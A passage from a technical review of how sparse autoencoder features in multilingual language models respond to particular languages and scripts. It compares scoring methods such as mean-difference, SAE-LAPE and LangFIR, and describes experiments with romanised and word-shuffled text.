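| 4 | 99278 | Kim, Seoul, Samsung, Korea, .kr |
| 10 | 125019 | 当, Mori, Petty, Touch, .jp |
| 12 | 67845 | Kim, Korea, Seoul, Park, Hyundai |
| 15 | 17864 | 이야기 ("story"), 있었다 ("there was"), 사람들이 ("people") |
| 15 | 41829 | 척, 찰, 림, 택, 리카, 니아 |
| 15 | 57880 | question marks, alone or with a quotation mark or bracket |

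The list for feature 67845 is consistent with its strongest examples. It contains the names of Korean people, places and companies, all in Latin letters, as one would expect of a feature for Korea as a topic. The list for feature 125019 contains nothing clearly Korean, even though this feature is more concentrated on Korean text than 67845 is.

Layer 15 is the model's last layer, so the token lists for its features leave out the least about their effects. Feature 41829 promotes Hangul syllables, including 리카 and 니아, which end the Korean spellings of "America" and "California". It may help the model spell foreign names, but confirming this would require checking its activation examples.

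Feature 57880 is odder, because question marks are common in many languages. It might fire just before the question mark in Korean questions, but it must also fire outside questions, because Andrylie and colleagues kept only features that fire in at least 98% of the sentences in some language.

Of the 22 Korean features with printed lists, eight have Hangul among their top ten tokens, and all eight are in layer 11 or later. Two more, 99278 and 67845, mostly promote Korean names in Latin letters. Most of the other lists look like random vocabulary, but those features may still have a function. Sorting the vocabulary always produces a top ten, even for a direction with no particular effect on any token, and a feature in layer 6 may work mainly through the nine layers after it.

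### Why inputs and outputs can disagree

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a feature as a pair of vectors. The encoder weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ determine when the feature fires, and the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ determines what it adds to the model's activations. Training does not force the two vectors to be the same. Sorting the vocabulary by $\mathbf{e}_t \cdot \mathbf{w}_i$, where $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, shows which input tokens would tend to activate the feature.

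Suppose that $\mathbf{w} = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{d} = (0.6,\ 0.8)$:

| Token | Embedding | Input score | Row of unembedding matrix | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 습니다 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.90 | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.14 |
| Seoul | (0.2, 0.7) | 0.20 | (0.3, 1.0) | 0.98 |

This feature responds mainly to a Korean verb ending and promotes the English name of a city. Readers would call it a Korean grammar feature if they saw only the activation examples, or a feature for Korea if they saw only the promoted tokens.

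Whether a feature's token lists are coherent depends heavily on its layer. Liu and Deng counted a list as coherent if its top tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if the scores were concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no early-layer features had coherent output lists, but more than half did in the last layer. Many input lists were coherent in the first layers, but almost none were after the first third of the model. An early Korean feature may therefore respond to recognisable tokens without promoting any, while a late one may promote Hangul even though it responds to no fixed set of tokens.

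In Gemma 2, which uses the same table for embedding and unembedding, both kinds of list were most often coherent in the first and last layers. Llama 3.2 1B also uses a single table, so the pattern from Llama 3.1 8B may not carry over to it. In any case, the input list is a poor guide to Andrylie and colleagues' features, because their autoencoder takes in the MLP's output, which does not contain the original embedding. Activation examples are better evidence of what makes those features fire.

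Liu and Deng also tested whether coherent output lists describe real effects. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they took 100 features with coherent lists from each tested layer, set each one to zero on the prompt that activated it most, and measured the change in the logit of its top token. They compared this with the effect of removing an equally large contribution from a feature without a coherent list. The feature with the coherent list had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1 for features with coherent lists and between 0.02 and 0.13 for those without.

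This supports taking a list such as Kim, Korea and Seoul seriously. However, the comparison measured the size of each change but not its sign, so it does not by itself show that these features raise the token's probability. It also used each feature's strongest prompt, and feature 67845 may have little effect where it fires weakly on a Korean verb ending.

### English features with conversational and formal examples

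The two English features that looked like style features, numbers 67343 and 5889 in layer 15, have the same problem as the Korean ones. The label for 67343 describes conversational fragments, but it fires in all 1,000 English sentences from XNLI, 986 from PAWS-X and 990 from FLORES+. PAWS-X is based on Wikipedia and contains little conversation. If the feature distinguishes conversation from other English at all, it must do so by how strongly it fires or how many tokens it fires on, and the published counts measure neither.

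Feature 5889, whose label describes formal or factual writing, fires in 2,997 of the same sentences. Its 16 published English examples include official reports and a legal definition, but at least five are transcribed speech, including one in which the speaker says "um" and "uh" while trying to remember a name. The label may still be right about individual tokens, such as names and numbers, but it is wrong about the kind of text.

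All the examples that Andrylie and colleagues print for these two features come from XNLI, which probably reflects how they chose the examples more than the features themselves. Each figure lists the number of examples from each dataset, then starts with a few in the feature's own language, all from the first dataset listed, which is XNLI for English and PAWS-X for Korean. A reader who saw only these figures could easily conclude that 67343 is a feature for telephone calls.

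XNLI also puts a space before apostrophes and other punctuation, as in "it 's". A feature that responds to this spacing could seem to track conversation. Removing the extra spaces from a few examples and running them again would test this.

Feature 5889 is not narrowly English either. The entropy of its firing rates across the 15 languages is 1.901, out of a maximum of about 2.71, so English can account for at most 54% of its total firing rate. The feature still meets the researchers' definition because no other language reaches half the English rate, but many of its firings are on other languages.

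### A "Turkish" feature for Romance verbs and a "Japanese" one for Bulgarian

Feature 97688 in layer 10 counts as Turkish by the same measure, but its label describes verb endings in Romance languages. All five examples in the top tenth of its activation range are Italian, with forms such as *pubblicherà* ("will publish") and *potrebbero* ("they could").

Many of the firing tokens in the Turkish examples are also verb endings, such as *-ecek*, which marks the future, and *-abiliriz*, which means "we can". This could be a shared feature for verb endings that happens to fire most often in Turkish and most strongly in Italian. But it fires on 64% of Turkish tokens, so it probably responds to more than verb endings. Comparing its activation on verbs and nouns in both languages would show how much of its activity verb endings explain.

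No such connection is obvious for feature 32154 in layer 8, which the measure classes as Japanese. It fires on 40% of Japanese tokens, but its strongest examples are Bulgarian, where it fires on parts of relative pronouns such as *който* ("who" or "which"). The tokens it promotes, such as "programma" and "contro", are neither Japanese nor Bulgarian. It may combine unrelated patterns, as the 2023 neuron did. Andrylie and colleagues caution that interpretations based on top examples may be biased towards whichever language activates a feature most strongly.

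The opposite error is also possible, because a feature's strongest examples may not be in the language it is specific to. Feature 8775 in layer 12 is Thai by their measure and fires in nearly every Thai sentence, but its label describes polite and tentative expressions in Japanese and Korean, and its two strongest examples are Japanese suggestions.

A firing rate counts weak and strong activations equally, and a list of top examples doesn't show how often the feature fires. The disagreements in these cases therefore don't show that either method is wrong. When the two disagree, the feature's description usually needs to cover both its strong and its weak activations.

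### How the top twenty can all be Korean

Even if all of a feature's top examples are Korean, half of its firings may be on other text. Suppose a corpus of a million tokens contains 1,000 Korean tokens, and a feature fires on 50% of those and 0.05% of the rest. It then fires on 500 Korean tokens and about 500 others. If it fires more strongly on the Korean tokens, the top twenty examples may still all be Korean.

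The cause is the base rate, the share of the corpus that is Korean. If $\pi$ is that share, $s$ the firing rate on Korean tokens and $r$ the firing rate on other tokens, then

$$P(\text{Korean} \mid \text{fires}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1 - \pi)\,r}$$

With $\pi = 0.001$, $s = 0.5$ and $r = 0.0005$, this gives a specificity of 50%. If half the corpus were Korean, the same feature would have a specificity of 99.9%. Features therefore look much more specific on test sets with equal amounts of text in each language than on ordinary web text, where Korean is rare.

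The rarer a script is in the training data, the more strongly a feature has to favor it to reach a given specificity. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, so the Arabic-script feature has to fire about 3,300 times as often on those tokens as on others to reach its specificity of 81%. The Korean feature in the example fires 1,000 times as often on Korean tokens as on others and reaches only 50%.

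Weak firings on other text may matter less than their number suggests. If the Korean firings in the example have an average strength of 4 and the others an average of 0.5, Korean accounts for 89% of the total activation. Bricken and colleagues found through a similar calculation that most of the Arabic-script feature's total activation came from Arabic script. They argue that strong activations matter most because they change the output more, although they consider this argument fully convincing only for one-layer models. Reporting both the share of firings and the share of total activation lets readers compare the two.

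### What to sample besides the top

The simplest remedy is to sample firings at random. If half of a feature's firings are outside Korean text, the chance that 20 random ones are all Korean is about one in a million. But 20 out of 20 is weak evidence that nearly all of the feature's firings are on Korean text, because at the usual 95% confidence level it rules out only shares below 86%. With 60 out of 60, that limit rises to 95%.

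Features usually fire weakly far more often than strongly, so a random sample will be mostly weak firings. To see how a feature's behaviour changes with activation strength, it is better to divide the activation range into equal intervals, as Bricken and colleagues did, and read perhaps ten examples from each. For feature 67845, the top interval would show Sejong and the bottom ones ordinary Korean sentences.

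Estimating overall specificity from such a sample requires weighting each interval by its number of firings. Suppose a feature has 900 weak firings, 45% of them on Korean text; 90 medium firings, 90% of them on Korean text; and 10 strong firings, all on Korean text. The plain average of the three percentages is 78%, but only 496 of the 1,000 firings, or about 50%, are on Korean text.

Reading the examples also requires a rule for which activations count as Korean. Bricken and colleagues found that some strong activations of a Hebrew feature fell on spaces and punctuation, which are outside the Hebrew blocks of Unicode. A test based on characters would count these as errors, even though they may occur in the middle of Hebrew text. To test a claim about language, it is better to classify each activation by the language of the surrounding sentence. Claims about script depend on the characters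 themselves, so spaces and punctuation should be left out of the count.

Finding Korean text on which a feature is inactive takes a separate search, for example by taking random Korean sentences and marking every token where the feature's activation is zero. For feature 125019, that would be about 73% of Korean tokens. A reader can then check whether these tokens have something in common, since they might be mostly verb endings, names, digits or the first pieces of split syllables. The search should also include texts from outside the original test set, such as casual dialogue, because a feature that is inactive there may be specific to formal Korean.

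Another feature may account for a gap in activation, as with the Arabic prefix *al-*. In a TopK dictionary, the silent feature's pre-activation can also help explain the gap. If it is positive and just below the cutoff, the feature responded to the Korean token but was excluded because other features had larger pre-activations. If it is zero or negative, the feature did not respond to the token at all.

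## Measuring how strongly a feature prefers one language

A dictionary can have more than 100,000 features, too many to read examples for, so researchers score every feature and read examples only for those that rank highest. The two main scores are the mean-difference score, which compares how strongly a feature is active in each language, and SAE-LAPE, which compares how often it fires in each. The same feature can rank high on one score and low on the other.

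### The mean-difference score

Deng and colleagues took the first 100 sentences of FLORES-200 in ten languages: English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Arabic. They ran them through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and recorded each feature's activation at every token. Let $\mu_L$ be a feature's mean activation over all tokens in language $L$, counting tokens where it is inactive as zero. With $K$ languages, its score for $L$ is

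$$\nu_L = \mu_L - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{J \neq L} \mu_J$$

Deng and colleagues ranked all features by $\nu_L$ and treated the top few as specific to $L$. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the top four features for each language scored well above a randomly chosen feature, whose score was close to zero. In most languages the top feature also scored far above the second. They left English out of their later experiments because it often behaves differently from other languages.

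A random feature is a weak baseline because most features in a large dictionary hardly ever fire, so they score near zero for every language. A stronger baseline would use features that fire about as often overall as the top-ranked feature. The ranking also has no cutoff, so it produces a top Korean feature even if the dictionary has no good one.

The score's main weakness comes from averaging over the other languages. Suppose a feature has a mean activation of 10 on Korean, 9 on Japanese and 0 on the other eight languages. Its Korean score is

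$$10 - \frac{9 + 8 \times 0}{9} = 9$$

Suppose a feature's score for a language is its mean activation on that language minus the average of its means on the other languages. Among ten languages, a feature with a mean of 10 on Korean, 9 on Japanese and 0 on the rest scores 9 for Korean. A feature with a mean of 9 on Korean and 0 on everything else gets the same score. The first feature is nearly as active on Japanese as on Korean, but the average spreads its Japanese activation over nine languages. Its Japanese score is about 7.9, so it could easily rank near the top of the lists for both languages. Adding unrelated languages makes the problem worse, since with 21 languages the first feature's Korean score rises to 9.55.

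In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, Deng and colleagues found that the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features. Subtracting the highest mean among the other languages, instead of the average of their means, would expose features shared between languages. The Korean and Japanese feature would then score 1, while the purely Korean one would still score 9.

The score is also in units of activation, which depend on how the autoencoder was scaled. If you double a feature's activations and halve the length of its direction, the reconstructed vector stays the same but $\nu_L$ doubles. Scores from different autoencoders are therefore not directly comparable.

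### Firing rates, entropy and filters

Andrylie and colleagues ignore strength and count firings. They adapted their method from language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang and colleagues had proposed in 2024 for single neurons. Let $p_L$ be the share of tokens in language $L$ on which a feature fires. Dividing by the sum over all languages gives shares that add up to 1, and the entropy measures how evenly they are spread:

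$$q_L = \frac{p_L}{\sum_J p_J}, \qquad H = -\sum_L q_L \ln q_L$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 if the feature fires in only one language and $\ln K$ if it fires equally often in all $K$. It is easier to interpret as $e^H$, the number of equally active languages that would give the same entropy. For example, an entropy of 0.69 corresponds to two languages.

Entropy alone would select many useless features, because one that fires on a single Korean token in the whole corpus has an entropy of 0. The original method excluded such cases with a minimum firing rate, set at the 95th percentile of all rates. That was 0.505 for the neurons of Llama 2 70B. Autoencoder features fire so rarely that the same percentile is 0.0007, which excludes almost nothing. SAE-LAPE therefore uses two other steps:

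1. Keep a feature only if, in at least one language, it fires on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the examples.
2. Assign the feature to every language in which its firing rate is at least half of its highest rate. A feature assigned to one language is language-specific, and a feature assigned to several is shared.

As Andrylie and colleagues describe it, the procedure has no entropy cutoff, so the filters determine which features are selected. A feature that fires on 40% of Korean tokens and 19% of tokens in each of the 14 other languages would count as Korean-specific, even though Korean makes up only 13% of its summed firing rates and its entropy is 2.68 out of a possible 2.71. Most of the features they selected have low entropy, but the entropy of an individual feature is still worth checking.

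### Two features that the scores rank in opposite order

Suppose a test set has four languages, and two features both fire on 60% of tokens in the first:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rates | 60%, 2%, 1%, 1% | 60%, 50%, 40%, 40% |
| Strength when active | 2 in every language | 10 in the first language, 2 in the others |
| Mean activations | 1.20, 0.04, 0.02, 0.02 | 6.0, 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 |
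| Mean-difference score for the first language | 1.17 | 5.13 |
| Entropy (maximum 1.39) | 0.30 | 1.37 |

B has a much higher mean-difference score than A, but A is much more specific by entropy. SAE-LAPE's half-rate rule assigns A to the first language only and B to all four.

B fires on 40% to 50% of tokens in the other languages, so it is not exclusive to the first. But it is five times as strong in the first language as elsewhere, a difference that SAE-LAPE misses. If the languages have equal amounts of text, 70% of B's total activation falls in the first one.

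Much of the disagreement comes from scale. Dividing each mean-difference score by the feature's mean activation in the first language gives 0.98 for A and 0.86 for B, which reverses their order. This adjustment doesn't fix the averaging problem, though. The Korean and Japanese feature is almost equally active in both languages but still scores 0.90, higher than B. SAE-LAPE would assign it to both languages if its firing rates were as close as its mean activations.

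Firing rates are better evidence than the mean-difference score for a claim that a feature does not fire outside Korean. The mean-difference score is more useful for finding features that add much more to the model's activations on Korean than on other text.

### What the 10% filter removes

A feature can fire only on Korean and still fail SAE-LAPE's filters. Suppose a feature fires once in every Korean sentence, on the final verb ending, and never in any other language. Its entropy is 0, but if sentences average 40 tokens, it fires on only 2.5% of Korean tokens. The 10% filter removes it, because a feature would have to fire on more than four tokens per sentence on average to pass.

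The same filter removes features for honorifics, single particles and most individual words. It would also remove a feature that fires only on Korean place names, unless the corpus is full of them. The 98% filter removes features for one kind of Korean text. For example, a feature that fires on half the tokens of casual Korean and on nothing else would fail if a tenth of the Korean sentences were formal.

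Andrylie and colleagues excluded these features deliberately because they were looking for features that are active throughout a language. So "no Korean features" under SAE-LAPE means only that there are no broad ones. Dictionary width also affects the count. If a wider dictionary splits one feature that fires on 24% of Korean tokens into three that fire on 8% each, the count drops from one to zero.

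### How many features pass, and in which layers

In Llama 3.2 1B, Andrylie and colleagues found 540 language-specific features among about two million (about 0.03%), spread over 16 dictionaries, one for each layer's MLP output. The method could not have found a large share. Each dictionary allows at most 32 active features per token, so the firing rates of all its features on Korean, for example, add up to at most 32, and no more than 319 features can have a rate above 10%. Over 16 layers, that limits any one language to about 5,100 features.

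The 540 features are also partly redundant. Those for the same language often fire on the same tokens, and some have moderately to highly correlated activations.

Most of the 540 features were in the middle and late layers, and the pattern in Gemma 2 was similar. Another 503 features in Llama were shared between languages. Those shared by 2 to 8 languages were also mostly in the middle and late layers, but those shared by 9 to 15 languages were mostly in the early and middle layers. Related languages tended to share more features. Russian and Bulgarian, for instance, shared many, though both also use the Cyrillic alphabet.

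Andrylie and colleagues see this as support for a three-stage account of multilingual models. Early layers turn words into representations that do not depend on language, middle layers process them, and late layers turn the result back into a particular language. The counts are consistent with this, but they cover only features that fire very often. Narrow features, which make up nearly all of the dictionary, could be distributed differently.

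The counts per language are harder to explain. The five languages in the autoencoders' training text each have fewer features than any of the other ten, though one might expect them to have the most. That text was 74% English, with German, Spanish, French and Italian making up the rest. The published lists contain 5 features for Spanish and 13 for German, compared with 22 for Korean and 26 for Russian.

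The 10% filter could explain this. Andrylie and colleagues suggest that English features may be finer-grained, so some may not activate often enough to pass. The training text contained little Korean, so the Korean features should be broader and pass easily. A high SAE-LAPE count may then indicate that the dictionary covers a language coarsely. Training matched dictionaries with and without Korean text would test this.

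### Identifying a text's language from its features

If these features are specific, they should be able to identify the language of new text. Andrylie and colleagues tested this on the 15 languages in WiLI-2018, a benchmark for identifying the language of written text. Their classifier goes through every token and layer, counts how often each language's features fire, and picks the language with the highest count:

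$$s_L = \sum_{\text{layers}}\ \sum_{\text{tokens}}\ \sum_{i \in F_L} \mathbb{1}[f_i > 0]$$

Here $F_L$ is the set of features assigned to language $L$ in that layer, and the last term is 1 if feature $i$ fires and 0 if it does not. They compared this with fastText, a standard text classifier, and with the same counting method applied to language-specific neurons. The last column gives the autoencoder classifier's F1 score on English, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

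| Model | Accuracy, autoencoder features | Accuracy, neurons | Accuracy, fastText | English F1, autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 97.2% | 61.7% | 98.3% | 0.902 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92.4% | 89.8% | 98.3% | 0.177 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91.7% | 92.2% | 98.3% | 0.000 |

On Llama, the features come close to fastText and far outperform the neurons, but on Gemma 2 9B, the neurons do slightly better than the features.

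Korean has an F1 of 0.995 in all three models, the same as with fastText. A program that checked for Hangul could identify Korean just as well, so languages that share a script are a better test. On Llama, Spanish and Portuguese score 0.934 and 0.933, compared with 0.985 and 0.966 for fastText.

For Gemma 2 9B, the classifier labelled none of the English texts correctly. It identified every Turkish text, but fewer than half of the texts it labelled Turkish were Turkish. Given its few errors on the other languages, it must have labelled more than four-fifths of the English texts as Turkish.

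Andrylie and colleagues attribute this mainly to a bias towards languages with more features, and English has the fewest in both Gemma models. The classifier adds up raw counts, so a language with more features tends to get a higher total. Suppose 26 Russian and 13 German features all fire equally often on their own language and never on the other. The classifier will then label a mixed text Russian if more than a third of its tokens are Russian.

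Something like this happened with a German sentence that gives the name of the chess player Olga Girja in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. The Russian features fired on the name in both scripts, and the classifier chose Russian. The bias is probably worse in Gemma because its JumpReLU dictionaries do not limit the number of active features per token, so weak firings can add up. A simple correction would be to divide each language's count by its average on known text in that language, though this would not help a language whose few features rarely fire.

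### Finding features without comparison languages

Both scores need text in several languages. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, use text in one language and random tokens instead. For Korean, their method would work as follows:

1. Take 100 Korean sentences. For each one, make a sequence of about the same length by drawing tokens at random from the model's vocabulary.
2. Run both sets through the model and the autoencoder, and record which features fire at least once in each sentence or sequence.
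3. List the features that fire in at least a share $\tau$ of the Korean sentences, and those that fire in at least a share $\tau$ of the random sequences. The default is $\tau = 1$, meaning all of them.
4. Remove the second list from the first. The features that remain count as Korean-specific.

Features for punctuation, spaces and other general properties of text should also fire on random tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, this step removed nearly all the candidates and usually left fewer than five features per language. The result stabilised at about 100 sentences, and the number of features changed little for $\tau$ of 0.8 or higher.

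Random tokens are not a substitute for other languages, however. A feature that responds to any grammatical sentence would fire on Korean but might not fire on random tokens, and the method would then label it a Korean feature. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work that used a similar contrast, between sentences and strings of non-words, to find units that respond to natural language in general. The method would also label a feature for both Korean and Japanese as specific to each language.

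They therefore checked their top features on English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese. Except for English, each language's top feature was strongly active on its own language and almost inactive on the other four. This is good evidence that those features are language-specific, but the check requires multilingual text, which the selection method was meant to avoid. Anyone using the method for Korean should at least test the selected features on some Japanese and English text.

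English again had the fewest features, and its top one was barely active. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model's general concepts may be entangled with English. The use of random sequences could also explain the result. A feature that responds to a fifth of the vocabulary has a 99.9% chance of activating on at least one token in a random sequence of 30, compared with 45% for a feature that responds to 2%. The vocabulary probably contains many pieces of English words, so the filter may remove features for English that it would keep for Korean.

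Wong and colleagues found the most language-specific features in the earliest and latest layers of Llama 3.1 8B, although the late ones were much more active. These layers differ from those found with SAE-LAPE, but it is not clear whether the selection method explains the difference, because Wong and colleagues also used a larger model and the residual stream instead of MLP outputs.

### The Tiny Aya taxonomy

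Most of these studies used models trained mainly on English. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya*, an informal community post from 2026, covers a model with 3.35 billion parameters built for more than 70 languages. The researchers trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on layer 28 of 36, using a balanced corpus of 61 languages. They then measured where each feature fired on about 1,000 FLORES-200 sentences per language.

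They sorted features into four classes. A feature is language-specific if at least 60% of its firing is in one language, and script-specific if at least 50% is in one writing system. It is universal if its firing is spread widely over scripts, with an entropy score of at least 0.70. The rest are mixed. These are the counts for the general-purpose version of the model:

| Class | Features | Share |
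|---|---|---|
| Universal | 12,504 | about 76% |
| Mixed | 2,640 | about 16% |
| Script-specific | 975 | about 6% |
| Language-specific | 226 | about 1.4% |

Three regional versions of the model gave similar results, with between 197 and 233 language-specific features.

The number of active features per token varied widely between languages, averaging about 645 for Irish, 398 for Welsh, 143 for English and 90 for Gujarati. Even without Irish and Welsh, the languages with the most active features had about 2.4 times as many as Gujarati. Tokenization does not seem to explain this, because languages whose words split into more pieces tended, if anything, to have slightly fewer active features per token.

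This imbalance distorted the first count of language-specific features, in which Irish accounted for 752 of 941. Cohere Labs corrected it by scaling the firing rates so that every language had the same total. Suppose a feature fires on 6% of Irish tokens, 2% of Gujarati tokens and no tokens in other languages. Irish has 75% of the raw firing, so the feature looks Irish-specific. Dividing each rate by the average number of active features in that language reduces the Irish share to about 30%, and the feature becomes Gujarati-specific.

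Even after the correction, Irish accounts for 93 of the 226 language-specific features, and 40 of the 61 languages have at most one. The 1.4% is therefore not typical of individual languages. TopK dictionaries largely avoid this problem because they allow the same maximum number of active features on every token.

The 76% also depends on how the autoencoder decides that a feature is active. The researchers trained it with an average of 64 active features per token, but the thresholds used afterwards let through about 140. The extra activations are weak but can make a feature look universal. Cohere Labs did not test other thresholds, layers or random seeds. It considers the finding that most features are shared more reliable than the exact percentage.

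"Universal" here means only that a feature fires across many scripts. It could be responding to a concept, but also to commas or digits.

### Why the percentages cannot be compared

The reported shares of language-specific features, 0.03% in Llama 3.2 1B and 1.4% in Tiny Aya, cannot be compared directly because they have different denominators. SAE-LAPE, which produced the Llama figure, divides by every feature in the dictionary, including those too rare to pass its filters. Among the features that do pass, 540 are language-specific and 503 are shared, so the same results could be reported as 52%.

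The definitions also select different features. Suppose four features have the firing rates below on a set of 15 languages, always with a strength of 1. Assume also that sentences have 40 tokens, each feature fires on tokens at random at the given rate, and every language has the same average number of active features per token:

| Firing rates | Mean-difference score for Korean | SAE-LAPE | LangFIR | Tiny Aya rules |
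|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% on Korean, 0% elsewhere | 0.40 | Korean-specific | Korean-specific | Korean-specific |
| 3% on Korean, 0% elsewhere | 0.03 | removed as too rare | removed, because it misses about 30% of Korean sentences | Korean-specific |
| 40% on Korean, 36% on Japanese, 0% elsewhere | 0.37 | shared by two languages | specific to each of them | specific to Hangul |
| 40% on Korean, 19% on each other language | 0.21 | Korean-specific | probably removed, because it is likely to fire on random tokens | universal |

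Only the first feature is Korean-specific under every definition. The third counts as a script feature under the Tiny Aya rules because 53% of its firing is on Korean, which is above the script threshold but below the language threshold. When only one language in the test set uses a script, as with Hangul, these two classes do not separate language from script.

Changing the set of languages can also change the result. Without Japanese, the third feature would look exactly like the first. A count of language-specific features is therefore meaningful only together with the languages, the thresholds and the number of features examined. For a single feature, publishing its firing rate and average strength in every language is more informative. Readers can then calculate the mean-difference score and the entropy themselves, and see whether the feature is nearly as active on Japanese as on the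 language it prefers.

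## Separating language from script, word order and context

Korean and Japanese differ in script, vocabulary and grammar, so if a feature fires more often on Korean, firing rates alone cannot show which difference is responsible. Controlled comparisons change one of these and hold the others fixed as far as possible. Researchers have rewritten text in Latin letters, shuffled the words in sentences, compared two alphabets that speakers of the same language use, and placed a word after text in another language. The two experiments on script seem to contradict each other because they measured different things.

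### Rewriting a language in Latin letters

Verma and colleagues started from FLORES+ sentences in 11 languages: Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian, Japanese, Chinese, Korean, English and Spanish. They used standard transliteration software to convert the non-Latin scripts to Latin letters. They made one version with accents and other marks, which in Hindi distinguish long vowels from short ones, and another without them.

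They then selected language-associated features separately for the original text and for each romanised version. They used SAE-LAPE but assigned a feature to a language only if its firing rate there was at least 80% of its highest rate, instead of half. This gives several sets of features for Korean, one for each way of writing it. To compare two sets $A$ and $B$, the researchers used Jaccard overlap, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either:

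$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If Hangul text gives 22 Korean features, romanised text gives 18, and 4 features are in both sets, the overlap is 4/36, or 0.11.

The autoencoder features selected for native and romanised text typically had an overlap below 0.3, as did the single neurons. The overlap averaged about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B and about 0.25 in Llama 3 8B. It was higher for Spanish, as expected, because Spanish already uses Latin letters. The two romanised versions of a language, one with accents and one without, shared only slightly more features with each other than with the original, so removing the accents alone changed many of the selected features.

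The features for romanised text also had almost no overlap with the English features, and Verma and colleagues conclude that the models process romanised text differently from both the original language and English. But the overlap is low partly because SAE-LAPE selects features that set a few languages apart from the rest, so any two languages should share few of them. The right baseline would be the overlap between English and Hindi in its own script.

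The selection thresholds also make the sets differ more than the features' activity does. A feature that fires on 11% of tokens in Hangul and 9% in romanised Korean falls on opposite sides of the 10% threshold, so it counts as a complete mismatch. The overlap therefore can't realistically be expected to reach 1.

Romanised Korean and Hangul share almost no tokens, so low overlap in the first layers is unsurprising. In Llama 3.2 1B, overlap between the two scripts rose to about 0.3 for neurons around layer 9 of 16 but stayed low throughout for autoencoder features. Verma and colleagues take this as evidence that the tokenizer alone doesn't explain the separation. But Heap and colleagues found that models with random weights also preserved token identity through many layers, so this test needs such a model as a control.

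### Whether the models can read romanised text

To find out whether the models could read romanised text, Verma and colleagues had them translate both versions into English, with eight example translations in the prompt. They scored the results with BERTScore, which compares a translation with a reference by the similarity of their word representations. In each cell, the score for the native script comes first and the score for Latin letters second:

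| Language | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.53 / 0.08 | 0.68 / 0.14 | 0.71 / 0.20 |
| Hindi | 0.58 / 0.14 | 0.72 / 0.42 | 0.76 / 0.53 |
| Russian | 0.68 / 0.42 | 0.75 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.72 |

Verma and colleagues argue that the larger models understand romanised text but still use different features for it. The Russian results are good evidence for this, since Gemma 2 9B translates Russian almost equally well in either alphabet. The Korean results are not, because all four models they tested mostly fail to translate romanised Korean. When a Korean feature doesn't activate on romanised text, the feature may be specific to Korean script, or the model may not understand the text.

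### Shuffling the words

Romanisation replaces nearly every token but keeps the word order. Verma and colleagues randomly shuffled the words of each sentence, which leaves the script and vocabulary unchanged, and selected the features again. They used about 1,000 examples per language from each of the datasets XNLI, PAWS-X and FLORES+ that covered the language.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the autoencoder features selected from original and shuffled text often had an overlap above 0.7 for Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Thai and the Cyrillic languages. The overlap was lower for several languages in Latin script, although the selection of single neurons remained stable. In Gemma 2 2B, overlap was high for both autoencoder features and single neurons. Average firing rates and entropies hardly changed after shuffling.

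Latin-script languages may show lower overlap because they share letters and many word pieces, whereas a Hangul syllable identifies the language as Korean on its own. If a piece occurs in both French and Spanish, a feature may depend on the neighbouring words to distinguish the two languages, and shuffling disrupts that context.

The results for Chinese, Japanese and Thai depend on how the text was split into words, which Verma and colleagues do not describe. These languages do not put spaces between words, so a program that splits at spaces would treat a whole Chinese clause as one word and barely shuffle the text, making high overlap unavoidable. Korean uses spaces, so its result is more reliable.

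Even for Korean, the test leaves much of the grammar in place. Korean attaches particles and verb endings to the preceding word, so 학교에서 ("at school") moves as a unit and keeps its particle 에서. A feature for that particle would still fire. High overlap shows that most of the selected features do not need whole words to be in the correct order. Those features could still depend on grammar within words, or only on Hangul.

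The average overlap under shuffling was about 0.60, so the selected set changes considerably even when every word stays the same. The overlaps for romanised text, 0.11 and 0.25, are well below 0.60, so script does have an effect in this experiment, but a smaller one than a comparison with 1 suggests.

### Features that predict properties of a language

A feature that responded to something deeper than spelling might vary with the properties that linguists use to classify languages. Verma and colleagues tested this with lang2vec, a database that describes languages by family, syntax and sounds, among other things. For each feature $n$ and each property $f$, they fitted a line across languages:

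$$y_f^{(k)} = \beta_{n,f}\,x_n^{(k)} + \epsilon^{(k)}$$

Here $x_n^{(k)}$ is the feature's mean activation on language $k$, and $y_f^{(k)}$ is the value of the property for that language, such as whether it belongs to a given family. They fitted the line on four-fifths of the languages and measured $R^2$, the share of variation it explained, on the rest. For each feature, they kept the best score within each group of properties.

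In Llama 3.2 1B's autoencoder features, language family was predictable from the early layers, and sound properties became predictable mainly in the deepest ones. Features selected for both native and romanised text predicted all three groups of properties better than features selected for only one. Verma and colleagues conclude that the more abstract information about a language is mainly in script-independent features.

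Single neurons that survived shuffling, however, predicted the properties about as well as those that did not. The paper is inconsistent about autoencoder features. Its main text reports the same result for them, but its appendix reports that features selected under only one condition scored higher than those that survived shuffling.

The early-layer result for language family may reflect script instead. In the romanisation experiment, Russian and Bulgarian are the only Slavic languages and also the only ones in Cyrillic, so a feature that detected only Cyrillic letters would predict "Slavic" perfectly. There are also only 11 languages, which leaves two or three in each test group, and the best of many scores will sometimes be high by chance. The result for features that survive romanisation is more informative, since a feature that still fires on romanised Russian cannot be a simple detector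 of Cyrillic.

### One language in two real alphabets

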